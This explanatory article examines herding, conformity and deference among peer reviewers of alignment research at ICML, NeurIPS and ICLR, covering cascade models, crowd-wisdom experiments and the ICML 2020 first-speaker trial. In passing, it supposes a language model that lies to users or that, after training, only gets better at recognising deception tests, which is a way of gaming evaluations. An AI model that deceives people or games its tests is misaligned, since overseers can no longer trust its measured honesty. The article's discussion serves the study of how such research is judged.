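# Herding and deference in peer review of alignment research

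## How machine learning venues review papers, and where alignment research is judged

In peer review, other researchers in a field judge a piece of work before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, the leading places to publish are three annual conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A handful of reviewers review and score each paper separately, then read each other's reviews, discuss the paper and often change their scores.

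Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. These same conferences review some of it. Other researchers build on the papers the conferences accept, so it matters whether four reviewers each judged a paper favourably on their own or three of them deferred to the fourth.

The conferences are very large. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, put ICML 2026 at over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers that year, about four each, and accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions. Nobody can read across a pool of that size, so each paper's outcome depends on its few reviewers and on the area chair, the senior reviewer who runs the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection.

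### From submission to decision

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR all run their reviewing on the website OpenReview and follow similar steps. These are the dates they set for their most recent rounds.

| Step | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reviews | due 12 March | due 25 June | released 29 October |
| Rebuttal and discussion with authors | 24 March to 7 April | 22 July to 3 August | 29 October to 11 November |
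| Closing discussion among reviewers and area chair | 31 March to 12 April | 3 to 10 August | 12 November to 2 December |
| Decision | 30 April | 24 September | 9 December |

Authors submit papers without their names, and reviewers' names are hidden from authors. But all three conferences let authors post their papers publicly, under their names, as preprints (papers put online before formal review). ICML tells reviewers not to search for the papers they are reviewing but admits that it cannot enforce this. A reviewer may therefore already know who wrote a paper and what people said about it online. Reviewers may also have seen earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, since ICLR keeps the reviews of rejected papers on its public site. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers not to seek out such reviews but does not object if they have already read them.

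Reviewers then bid on the abstracts that interest them and that they feel qualified to judge. The organisers assign papers by combining these bids with scores for how closely each reviewer's own work matches the submission. ICML aims for four reviewers per paper and requires at least three high-quality reviews. Each reviewer handles five or six papers. Reviewers need roughly the research experience of a second-year graduate student, and area chairs must be at least at the level of junior faculty. ICML shows reviewers' names to the area chair but hides them from the other reviewers, so the area chair can tell whether a reviewer is a student or a professor, while the other reviewers can only guess from the prose.

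Each reviewer then writes a review alone, with an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) at ICML and NeurIPS, and a confidence rating from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). The score a reviewer submits before seeing the other reviews is called the initial score, and it is the closest the process comes to an independent judgement. The separation has gaps, because area chairs recruit emergency reviewers when someone misses the deadline, and NeurIPS may ask for further reviews after the authors have replied. At ICLR the reviews are public as soon as they are released, so a reviewer who joins later can read them before writing.

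Under a rule that NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* dates to 2026, the area chair writes a first meta-review, or summary judgement, before the authors respond. The area chair sorts the paper into one of three groups: heading toward rejection, in need of clarification, or (for relatively few) set for acceptance. The meta-review is meant to help authors see which objections matter, but NeurIPS also tells reviewers to read it with the other reviews at the start of the discussion. So before reviewers have talked to each other, they see which way the area chair, who has the most say over the outcome, is leaning.

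The rebuttal is the authors' written reply to the initial reviews. NeurIPS gives authors five days to write it and shows it to reviewers only after that period ends. ICML allows three messages of up to 5,000 characters: the rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors. ICLR holds the exchange in public and lets authors revise the paper. Anyone with an account may comment, but outsiders must use their own names. An ICLR reviewer can therefore see a well-known researcher's signed opinion of the paper next to the official reviews.

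In the discussion phase, which follows the initial reviews, reviewers can see all the other reviews of the paper, exchange views with each other and the area chair, and change their scores. ICML encourages reviewers to write to each other without waiting for the area chair, especially where their reviews conflict. It also requires a final justification, in which reviewers explain their recommendation and say whether the rebuttal changed it, but it does not ask whether the other reviewers did. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that consensus is valuable but not mandatory, and that chairs rarely overrule a unanimous panel. The statement about chairs may well be accurate, but it also gives reviewers who want their verdict to hold a reason to persuade the others or join them. In its 2026 round, ICLR encouraged area chairs to hold a virtual meeting with the reviewers of borderline papers, after which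 each reviewer gave a final recommendation.

The area chair then recommends a decision. ICML asks area chairs to base this recommendation on the content of the reviews and not just on average scores. NeurIPS advises them to judge the quality of a review and to discount the reviewer's stated confidence, which "may be more a measure of personality". An area chair can go against the reviewers, but NeurIPS expects anyone who overrules a unanimous panel to write a justification as thorough as a full review. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs at NeurIPS, compare decisions across papers and settle them with the program chairs, who run the conference.

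In November 2025, a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the hidden identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of ICLR's submissions. ICLR learned of a file covering 10,000 of them. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR reset every score to its state before the rebuttal, froze the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. Afterwards it found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. This doesn't show that discussion makes no difference, because the new chairs could still read the discussion that had already taken place, and the overall pattern can stay stable even if the outcome changes for many individual papers.

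### How one judgement can sway another

Herding means following what others say or do instead of using one's own information. For example, a reviewer is herding if she finds a proof convincing, then sees three low scores and lowers her own without looking at the proof again.

Conformity means moving one's stated judgement towards the group's, whether or not one is persuaded. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines. When everyone before them had given the same plainly wrong answer, they repeated it about a third of the time. Asch's subjects answered aloud in front of the group, and a reviewer who posts a note to three colleagues faces a milder form of the same pressure.

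Anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting value, such as one's own first score. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who watched a rigged wheel stop at 65 gave a median guess of 45% for the African share of United Nations members, while those who saw it stop at 10 gave a median guess of 25%. Anchoring on one's own score works against the other effects, because it keeps a reviewer close to her first score even when a good argument should have changed her mind.

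Deference means giving another person's judgement extra weight because of their confidence, rank or reputation. It is reasonable when these reflect what the person knows. A reviewer who works on language models and knows little game theory should probably defer to a game theorist on whether an equilibrium exists, but it is much less clear whether she should also defer on the paper's importance.

Reviewers can also have good reason to change their scores during discussion. Suppose a paper presents a tool that detects when a language model is lying, with 95% accuracy, and a reviewer gives it a 5. A colleague then points out that the lies in the test set are all longer than the honest answers, so a tool that only counted words would do as well. The reviewer confirms this in the appendix and drops her score to 3. She could check the argument herself, and would have accepted it from anyone. If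 the colleague had instead written only "unconvincing" beside a score of 2, and she had dropped to 3 because of that, she would have been herding. The conference's records show the same change from 5 to 3 in both cases, so counting the reviewers who move towards the group is not enough to determine how many of them herd.

### The venues for alignment research

Besides the main conferences, alignment researchers present their work at workshops (smaller meetings, many attached to a conference) and publish it in traditional journals, on preprint servers, and on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work and comment on each other's. The organisers of the Alignment journal, a new publication for the field, criticised all of these venues in 2026. In their view, conferences publish some strong alignment work but favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding,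 and they rely on a restricted pool of rushed and weakly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter submissions poorly, are expensive to attend, and give authors no formal publication. Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack expertise in the alignment literature. Preprints and forum posts appear immediately, but only the most popular get deep expert scrutiny.

The organisers were arguing for a competitor, so their account is more an argument than a neutral survey. But NeurIPS agrees with them on one point, telling its area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", to the benefit of mainstream approaches.

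These complaints date back to at least 2021, when *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a forum post, started a long exchange about them. The post predicted that a paper at NeurIPS would get useful reviews, but not reviews that dealt with alignment the way most alignment researchers would. It assumed that conference reviewers looked mainly at short-term relevance to machine learning. Some work hardly fitted conferences at all, such as *Logical Induction*, a theoretical paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

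A commenter who followed publishing in the field thought the situation was improving quickly. Several conferences had added keywords for AI safety, reviewers under those keywords were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic, and the researchers who had written the past year's ten or so safety papers would soon be reviewing others. He agreed that some work was still very hard to publish and that researchers felt pressure to write more conventional papers, but he estimated that about two great papers a year could not get into a top venue.

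These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a reviewer can be well disposed to safety research and check the experiments carefully but never ask whether the method would help with the systems whose risks motivated the paper. Another commenter gave a reason to expect such gaps to persist. In this account, researchers motivated by AI risk often choose a topic because mainstream academia neglects it, and tend to move on once it gains standing. If that is right, qualified reviewers will be scarcest where the alignment work is newest.

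The exchange also covered whether peer review gives deep feedback. The post's author thought that Alignment Forum comments rarely went as deep as a proper review, and that the only real peer review of such work took place in private shared documents, where other readers never see it and newcomers without contacts cannot get it. A commenter who had published in specialised journals such as *Health Security* found it "farfetched" that a journal would do better than the forum and informal discussion. The author largely conceded the point about private documents but not the one about the forum. These are a few people's accounts of their own experience. Nobody in the thread had compared reviews of the same paper from different venues, which would be needed to settle the matter.

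Two remarks in the thread bear on reviewers' independence. The post's author argued that anonymity is close to impossible in a small field, having learned during a PhD to identify the few reviewers who knew enough to examine the work in depth. Where that is true, hiding names does little to stop deference. One commenter, tired of slow reviews, proposed booking reviewers for a two-hour call to read and discuss the paper together. That would be quick, but it would eliminate the initial score.

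### Why alignment claims are hard to check

When a paper presents a better image classifier, a reviewer can look at its accuracy on a standard test. Some alignment claims can also be checked directly. If a paper describes an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone with access to the model can try it.

Many other alignment papers concern systems that do not exist yet. For example, a paper might propose a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has to use a stand-in, such as non-experts supervising a current model on questions to which the experimenters know the answers. A reviewer can check whether the experiment was sound, but has to judge whether its result would carry over to a system whose answers nobody knows how to mark. That question is usually the reason the paper was worth writing. Similarly, a reviewer of theoretical work can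 verify a theorem but may have no test for whether it matters to alignment.

The second difficulty is that few alignment goals have an agreed measure of success. If training makes a model give fewer deceptive answers on a test, the model may have become more honest or better at recognising the test. A detector that finds no deception may have missed it. Researchers also disagree about the foundations. In the 2021 thread on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, participants debated whether the field was ready for a textbook. One argued that it was not, because the first chapters would differ completely from one research direction to the next. Others replied, correctly, that psychology textbooks routinely present rival theories side by side. A reviewer, however, has to give a paper a single score, even when rival theories would lead to different judgements of it.

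A reviewer who cannot check a claim has good reason to give more weight to her colleagues' opinions of it, though they may be no better able to check it. For many of these papers, no later result will show within a few years whether the panel was right, so a mistaken consensus can go unnoticed for a long time.

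## Why judgements that copy each other carry less information

Four reviewers are better than one because their mistakes partly cancel out. One may miss a flaw while another is too harsh about the writing, but the panel's average score is usually closer to the paper's real merit than a typical single score. If all four make the same mistake, averaging doesn't remove it. The more strongly the reviewers' errors are correlated, the more accuracy the panel loses, and the loss is simple to calculate.

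### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose a paper has a true merit, and each of n reviewers gives it a score equal to that merit plus a random error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The panel's mean score is off by the mean of the n errors. To get the variance of that mean, add up the variances and covariances of all the errors and divide by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances (counting each pair in both orders), each equal to rσ². So:

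variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For fully independent reviewers, r is 0 and the variance is simply σ²/n. The effective number of reviewers is the number of fully independent reviewers who would give as much information as the actual, correlated ones. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

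With four reviewers and r = 0.2, this is 4/1.6, or 2.5. With r = 0.5, it is 4/2.5, or 1.6, so the four reviews carry less information than two independent ones would.

| Actual reviewers | Effective number at r = 0 | at r = 0.2 | at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

The bottom row follows from rewriting the denominator as nr + (1 − r). When r is between 0 and 1, this is more than nr, so the effective number is less than n/(nr), which is 1/r. At r = 0.5, a thousand reviewers provide less information than two independent ones. A conference may therefore improve its decisions more by lowering r than by recruiting more reviewers.

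Organisers can't estimate r from the agreement between reviewers' scores alone, because reviewers also agree when some papers really are better than others, and r concerns only their errors. They also need a separate measure of each paper's merit, which is hard to find for much alignment research. Reviewers who never communicate can also have correlated errors, for instance because they learned the same assumptions in graduate school.

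The formula also assumes that σ², the variance of each reviewer's error, stays fixed, but a good discussion should reduce it. Suppose discussion raises r from 0.2 to 0.5 in a panel of four. The variance of the mean goes from 0.4 times the old σ² to 0.625 times the new one, so it falls only if σ² falls by more than 36%. A colleague could easily cause a drop that large by pointing out that a lie detector may only be counting words, but probably not by writing "unconvincing".

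### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out a version of this for yes-or-no votes in 1785. Suppose three reviewers vote to accept or reject a paper, and each is right 70% of the time. If they vote independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

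A single copier is enough to make a panel of three no more accurate than one reviewer. If the third reviewer always copies the first, the two of them outvote the second whenever she disagrees, so the panel is right exactly when the first reviewer is.

Copying also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the verdict is right. Three independent reviewers agree on the right verdict 34.3% of the time and on the wrong one 2.7% of the time, so their unanimous verdicts are right in about 93% of cases. Three reviewers who copy are always unanimous, but they are right in only 70% of cases. The area chair sees the same three votes either way. Chairs' reluctance to overrule a unanimous panel is sensible when the reviewers are independent and much less so when they copy.

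Independence helps only if reviewers are right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent reviewers is right 35% of the time. If most reviewers undervalue an unfashionable subject, adding more independent reviewers makes them more likely to reject good papers on it.

### Information cascades

People may copy each other out of laziness or timidity, but two papers from 1992 showed that fully rational people can end up copying too. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%). Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

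The first person goes to restaurant A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51% chance that A is better and goes there too. She would have done so whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

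In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such a sequence goes wrong. Their model applies easily to reviewers who judge the same paper one after another. In this version, the paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Each then announces "accept" or "reject", knowing the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them.

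The first reviewer follows her impression. If the second has the same impression, he gives the same verdict. If his impression conflicts with her verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.

The third reviewer's choice depends on whether the first two agreed. If they split, their verdicts cancel and she follows her own impression, as the first reviewer did. If both accepted, she accepts even when her own impression is bad, because the first reviewer certainly had a good impression, the second probably did, and together they outweigh hers. The fourth reviewer knows that she would have accepted either way, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He faces the same decision she did and accepts too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a sequence of choices in which later people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier people's choices.

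Suppose the paper is good. A wrong cascade starts after two reviewers if both have bad impressions (0.3 × 0.3, or 9%), or if the first has a bad impression and the second has a good one but the coin comes up "reject" (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5%). The total is 19.5%. By the same reasoning, a correct cascade starts 59.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases, the two verdicts split and the next pair starts again with the same odds. In the long run, the share of cascades that are wrong is 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about a quarter. A long queue therefore ends up with a verdict that is right about 75% of the time, which is worse than a majority vote of three reviewers who never saw each other's verdicts.

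The exact share of wrong cascades depends on how people break ties. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own impression instead of tossing a coin. The second person's verdict then always reveals what he thought, and the share of wrong cascades falls to about 15.5%. Under that rule, an endless queue is about as accurate as a majority vote of five independent reviewers.

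Cascades are also fragile. Even a cascade of a thousand people rests on the evidence of the first few, and everybody in the model knows this. A single piece of public evidence can be enough to make people use their own impressions again, even if it is weaker than one person's private impression. In peer review, one reviewer who reruns the code might provide that evidence.

In the 1992 model, if the person with the most accurate impressions goes first, everyone else follows her, and their verdicts reveal nothing about their own evidence. If the others are all equally accurate, everyone from the third person on does better when the first person is slightly less accurate than the rest, rather than slightly more, because the second person then trusts his own impression over hers and his verdict gives the others new information.

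### How far this applies to conference review

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch themselves used peer review as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections should lean further. But their example concerns journals that consider a paper in turn, and several of the model's assumptions fail for a conference panel.

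The main assumption in the 1992 models of herding is that people decide in sequence. Conference reviewers write their initial scores alone, so they have nobody to copy. Both 1992 papers include a remedy much like this. Banerjee noted that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues made a similar point about hiding a set of early choices until everyone in the set has chosen. A panel does this when it submits four initial scores before anyone can read the others, though reviewers who join late at ICLR are an exception.

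The model also assumes that people see only each other's verdicts. If everyone could see the private evidence behind every earlier choice, the shared evidence would keep growing, and people far enough down the queue would almost always choose correctly. Conference reviews fall between these two cases. A reviewer who writes "the proof of Lemma 3 assumes what it sets out to prove" gives the others evidence they can check, while a comment like "the novelty seems limited" reveals little more than the score does.

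Scores are also finer than a choice between two options. A reviewer who would have given a 6 but gives a 5 because of her colleagues still shows that she likes the paper. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, cascades usually don't form when people can choose from a continuous range and small changes in belief change their choice. But adding options doesn't always help, since people may settle too early on an attractive one in the middle. A panel that wants to finish could settle on a borderline score this way.

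People in laboratory experiments also break out of cascades more often than the theory predicts, because they give their own evidence more weight than they should under the theory. But nobody in the model gains anything by agreeing, and a reviewer with five other papers to discuss may be glad to end an argument.

A strict cascade is therefore unlikely in a panel that already has four independent reviews. It is more plausible where verdicts arrive one at a time without reasons, for example when reviewers announce in turn that they are lowering their scores, or when a paper is resubmitted to another conference and the new reviewers know it was rejected before.

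### Herding from one paper to the next

Herding in the published literature can also affect every reviewer who draws on it. Park, Peacey and Munafò (2014) modelled this mathematically in *Modelling the Effects of Subjective and Objective Decision Making*. Scientists in the model test a hypothesis with experiments that are imperfect but correct on average, and noisier on controversial topics. Each scientist writes up a conclusion, and a peer reviews the paper before a decision on publication. Published papers partly influence later scientists' conclusions. According to LSE's *Can peer review be improved* (2014), each new paper then adds less information, and authors begin to herd. They can settle on the wrong answer because the early papers give a false impression of what everyone privately thinks.

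The team compared "objective" review, in which reviewers may not let their private information affect the decision, with "subjective" review, in which they may. Under subjective review, a reviewer whose own results contradict the trend can hold back a paper that merely follows it. Some subjectivity helped the scientific community estimate the truth, because it reveals information that would otherwise stay private. According to Nature's *Peer reviewers urged to speak their minds*, subjectivity slowed herding in contentious fields and sometimes reversed it.

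This result comes from a model in which the herd is made up of authors writing one paper after another, not reviewers discussing the same paper. It also depends on private opinions being informative. An alignment researcher who doubts a new detection method because her own attempts to build one failed has information that the field needs, unlike a reviewer who doubts it because he finds the whole subject silly. An area chair may find it hard to tell the two apart. Reviewers should probably state their private evidence openly so that colleagues can weigh it, instead of letting it lower a score without explanation.

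### When exchanging opinions improves a group's answer

Experiments have given a more mixed picture of social influence than the mostly harmful one described so far. The best-known negative result comes from *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, factual questions such as how many murders the police had registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered each question five times, and was paid for accurate answers. Between answers, the students saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

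When students saw others' estimates, the spread of their answers shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true value tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers, so an outsider who consulted the group would have been more likely to be misled. The students also grew more confident.

What happened to the individual students is easy to miss. Lorenz and colleagues measured error with a simple identity, the diversity prediction theorem:

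error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Suppose a paper deserves a 4 and its reviewers give it 1, 2, 4 and 5. The mean is 3, so the panel's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 4, 0 and 1, which average 3.5, and the diversity (the variance of the scores) is 2.5. If the reviewers now all move to 3, the average individual squared error drops to 1 and the diversity to 0, but the panel's squared error is still 1. The two lowest scorers are closer to the truth, the one who gave a 5 is as far off as before, and the one who was exactly right is now off by 1. The area chair gets the same mean score as before, but can no longer use the reviewers' disagreement to judge how uncertain the panel was.

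The identity means that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must on average have become more accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed six experiments and found that estimates became more similar in 90% of 2,236 trials. Individuals usually became more accurate, even in many cases where the group's average got worse. Some of the dispute over whether influence helps is therefore about which error to measure. The group's error matters more for a conference's decisions, because they are based on the panel.

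For the group's average to improve, it has to move towards the truth, and that requires some people to have more influence than others. If everyone has equal influence and keeps averaging their view with everyone else's, the group converges on the mean it started from. Pilgrim and Becker put this in a formula:

change in the group's mean / initial spread = inequality of influence × correlation between influence and initial error

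The errors in this formula are signed, so the mean rises if people who guessed too high have more influence. Unequal influence helps when the more accurate people have more influence, although a group that relies on them too heavily can overshoot. It does harm when people close to the average have too much influence. Suppose a paper deserves a 4. Three reviewers give it a 2, and a fourth, who noticed something the others missed, gives it a 6, so the mean is 3. If the group discounts the 6 because it is an outlier, the mean drops towards 2.

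In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to one of three conditions and asked them for numerical estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar. In the first condition, everyone saw the answers of the same number of others. In the second, one central person had far more influence than the rest. In the third, a control, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Group estimates became more accurate when everyone was equally connected. When one person was central, the group's estimate moved toward that person's and was as likely to get worse as to get better.

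The equally connected groups improved because people who were closer to the truth changed their answers less, which gave them more influence on the average without anyone having to identify them. Becker (2018) notes in his dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found the same tendency. That makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. In both, people exchanged only numbers, and everyone's answer was equally visible. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 groups in each condition, and they did record a slight fall in the group's error, which they attributed to the skewed way people guess large numbers. Their result is weak evidence that influence fails to help, but much better evidence that it makes people more alike and more confident.

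Neither experiment let people give reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes one that did, with an audience of 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. People first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. Answering a question a second time without having discussed it cut the error by less than 3%.

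In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments as the most important way they had reached agreement. People sometimes misjudge what persuaded them, but the groups' answers were also more accurate than those given by any of seven simple rules for combining the initial numbers, including taking the median and following the most confident member.

This is encouraging for discussion among reviewers, but the headline number comes from combining several groups. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' initial answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than that of their ten members' initial answers. Discussion made answers more alike within a group but further apart between groups, so much of the benefit appeared only when the researchers averaged across groups that had never met. Drawing the revised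 answers from people in different groups instead of the same ones cut the error by another 26%. A conference paper has one panel, so it gets the equivalent of one group's answer.

A panel can also become like the centralised groups, for instance if its members follow the area chair's first meta-review or defer to the only reviewer who understands a technical paper's method. Whether this helps the panel depends on whether that person is right.

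All of these experiments used questions with known answers, and Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding would be stronger for opinions that have no correct answer. The mechanism that helped in Becker's experiment may also be weaker in peer review, because it works only if the people least willing to revise their judgements are the most accurate. A reviewer might refuse to change her score because she has checked the proof, or because she has already committed to the score in writing.

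## Whether the first speaker sways the discussion

Whoever posts first in the discussion phase may have an advantage, because the first message can determine which strengths and flaws the others talk about, and anyone who disagrees has to do so openly. Area chairs can influence who posts first. One chair may ask the reviewer with the most extreme score to begin, another may ask the most senior reviewer, and a third may write the first message herself. If the first speaker sways the panel, whether a paper is accepted depends partly on how its area chair starts the discussion.

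### First proposals in laboratory groups

Psychologists call the first speaker's influence on a group's decision the first-advocacy effect. In 1987, McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel found that the first solution anyone proposed during a discussion predicted the group's decision better than the opinions its members had given privately beforehand, according to the summary in Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*.

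Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna (1991), in *The Equalization Phenomenon*, studied groups with one high-status member and three low-status ones. Each group made some decisions face to face and comparable ones by e-mail. In the face-to-face meetings, the first people to argue for a solution had more influence than those who did so later, and the high-status member was more often first. These inequalities were pronounced only when that member's expertise was relevant to the task. By e-mail, high- and low-status members shared the role of first advocate, and influence was more equal. The e-mail groups are the closer comparison to conference reviewers, who also discuss papers in writing, usually without knowing each other's names.

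Most of the first speakers in this research chose to speak first, which makes the results hard to interpret. An assertive person may tend both to speak first and to get her way, so she might have dominated the group even if she had spoken last. The first proposal may also predict the decision without influencing it. If all four members of a panel already lean towards rejection, whoever speaks first will probably propose rejection, and the panel will probably reject the paper.

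Weisband addressed the first problem in 1992 by choosing some of the first speakers at random. As Stelmakh and colleagues describe it, these speakers had much less influence than those who had volunteered. But the groups knew that the choice was random, so they may not have treated the speaker as a leader. Weisband also found that first advocates swayed the group when they stepped in after some general discussion, once they had a sense of the others' views but before anyone had proposed a specific decision.

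### The design of the ICML 2020 trial

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first speaker sways the discussion of real papers at ICML 2020. They chose the openers at random and did not tell the other reviewers. They started with the 4,625 papers still under review when the discussion phase began, and looked for borderline papers with split scores. These had a mean initial score between 2.7 and 4.5 on the six-point scale, with at least one score of 4 or more and at least one of 3 or less. To avoid overloading reviewers, they asked each one to open at most one discussion and contribute to at most one other. That left 1,544 papers, whose discussions involved 2,797 reviewers.

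The team then divided the papers into two groups at random. For 755 papers, they asked the reviewer who gave the highest initial score to open the discussion, and later asked the reviewer who gave the lowest to contribute. For the other 789, they asked the lowest scorer to open and the highest scorer to contribute later.

The second request was necessary because many reviewers never join the discussion. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers posted in only 30% of the discussions open to them. If the team had written only to the openers, more supporters would have joined the discussion in the first group and more critics in the second. Papers in the first group might then have done better because they had more supporters, even if the order of speaking made no difference.

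The second request seems to have solved this problem. The most positive reviewer took part in the discussion of 79% of papers in both groups, and the most negative took part in 87% in the first group and 84% in the second. The discussions were also about equally long, averaging 4.4 and 4.2 messages.

The team opened the discussion pages without announcing it, e-mailed the openers first, and notified the other reviewers two days later. The e-mails went out in the program chairs' name and did not mention an experiment, so the opener looked like an anonymous colleague who had decided to speak first. If reviewers had known about the experiment, they might have discounted the opener's message, as Weisband's groups may have done, or taken care not to be swayed.

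The team told the participants about the experiment after the review process ended. The ethics board at Carnegie Mellon University had approved the deception. Area chairs already had different ways of choosing who opened the discussion, so the team argued that the trial would add no unfairness beyond what papers already faced. Two of the researchers were program chairs at the conference and one was an area chair, and none of the three knew which papers were in the trial.

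### What happened to the papers

| | Positive reviewer asked to open | Negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Opened by the most positive reviewer | 53% | 9% |
| Opened by the most negative reviewer | 15% | 59% |
| Openers' mean initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in openers' mean score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in mean score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in standard deviation of a paper's scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |
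| Acceptance rate | 21% | 25% |

The requests changed who spoke first. A reviewer opened the discussion for 1,140 papers, and these reviewers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The first group had an acceptance rate of 21%, against 25% for the other group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if panels herd towards the first speaker. The difference is not statistically significant (p = .122), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time if the order made no difference. In the journal version, which has the same title, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) used a different test and got a p-value of .104.

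The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −8 to +1 points. Herding would produce a positive difference, so any herding effect within this range is small. The scores also show little sign of herding. Reviewers' mean score barely changed in either group, and the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −0.03 to +0.04 of a point.

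The openers moved towards the rest of the panel. The average initial score was 3.52 in both groups. The first group's openers started about 0.5 above it and the second group's about 0.8 below, and they closed roughly a fifth to a quarter of that gap. The other reviewers moved in the opposite direction by about enough to cancel this out. Within each paper, the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) fell from about 1.1 to 0.9, by the same amount in both groups.

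Some reviewers had received requests about two papers, so the results for different papers were not fully independent. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 937 papers for which each reviewer had at most one of the two roles and the extreme scores were at least two points apart. The acceptance rate was 21% in the first group and 26% in the second (p = .079). This difference was closer to statistical significance than in the earlier analysis, but in the opposite direction to herding.

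### How much room is left for herding

Many reviewers ignored the request to open, which shrinks any measured difference between the groups. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in one group and 9% in the other, a difference of 44 points. The difference for the most negative reviewer was also 44 points, so the requests replaced a negative opener with a positive one in about 44% of papers. If the requests affected acceptance only by changing who opened, the effect of the opener is the difference in acceptance rates between the groups divided by 0.44. This raises the top of the interval from 1 point to about 2, so imperfect compliance alone does not hide a large herding effect.

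The choice of papers matters more. The team wanted papers whose outcome was still open, but had to identify them from their initial scores. After the discussions, area chairs classed only 30% of the trial's papers as borderline, compared with 18% of the other submissions. If the first speaker can change the outcome only for that 30%, and the requests worked equally well for them, dividing by 0.3 as well as 0.44 puts the top of the interval between 7 and 8 points. This calculation is pessimistic because some papers may have been borderline until the discussion settled them. But an effect of that size would matter to authors, and the trial's results don't rule it out for the closest cases.

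The trial also compared only the two extremes. A reviewer with a middling score might have a different effect if she opened the discussion, perhaps because the others see her as neutral. Area chairs opened most of the 404 discussions that no reviewer opened, but the team did not randomly assign them to do so, so the trial provides no estimate of their influence. That estimate is important now that NeurIPS has area chairs write a first meta-review before the discussion begins.

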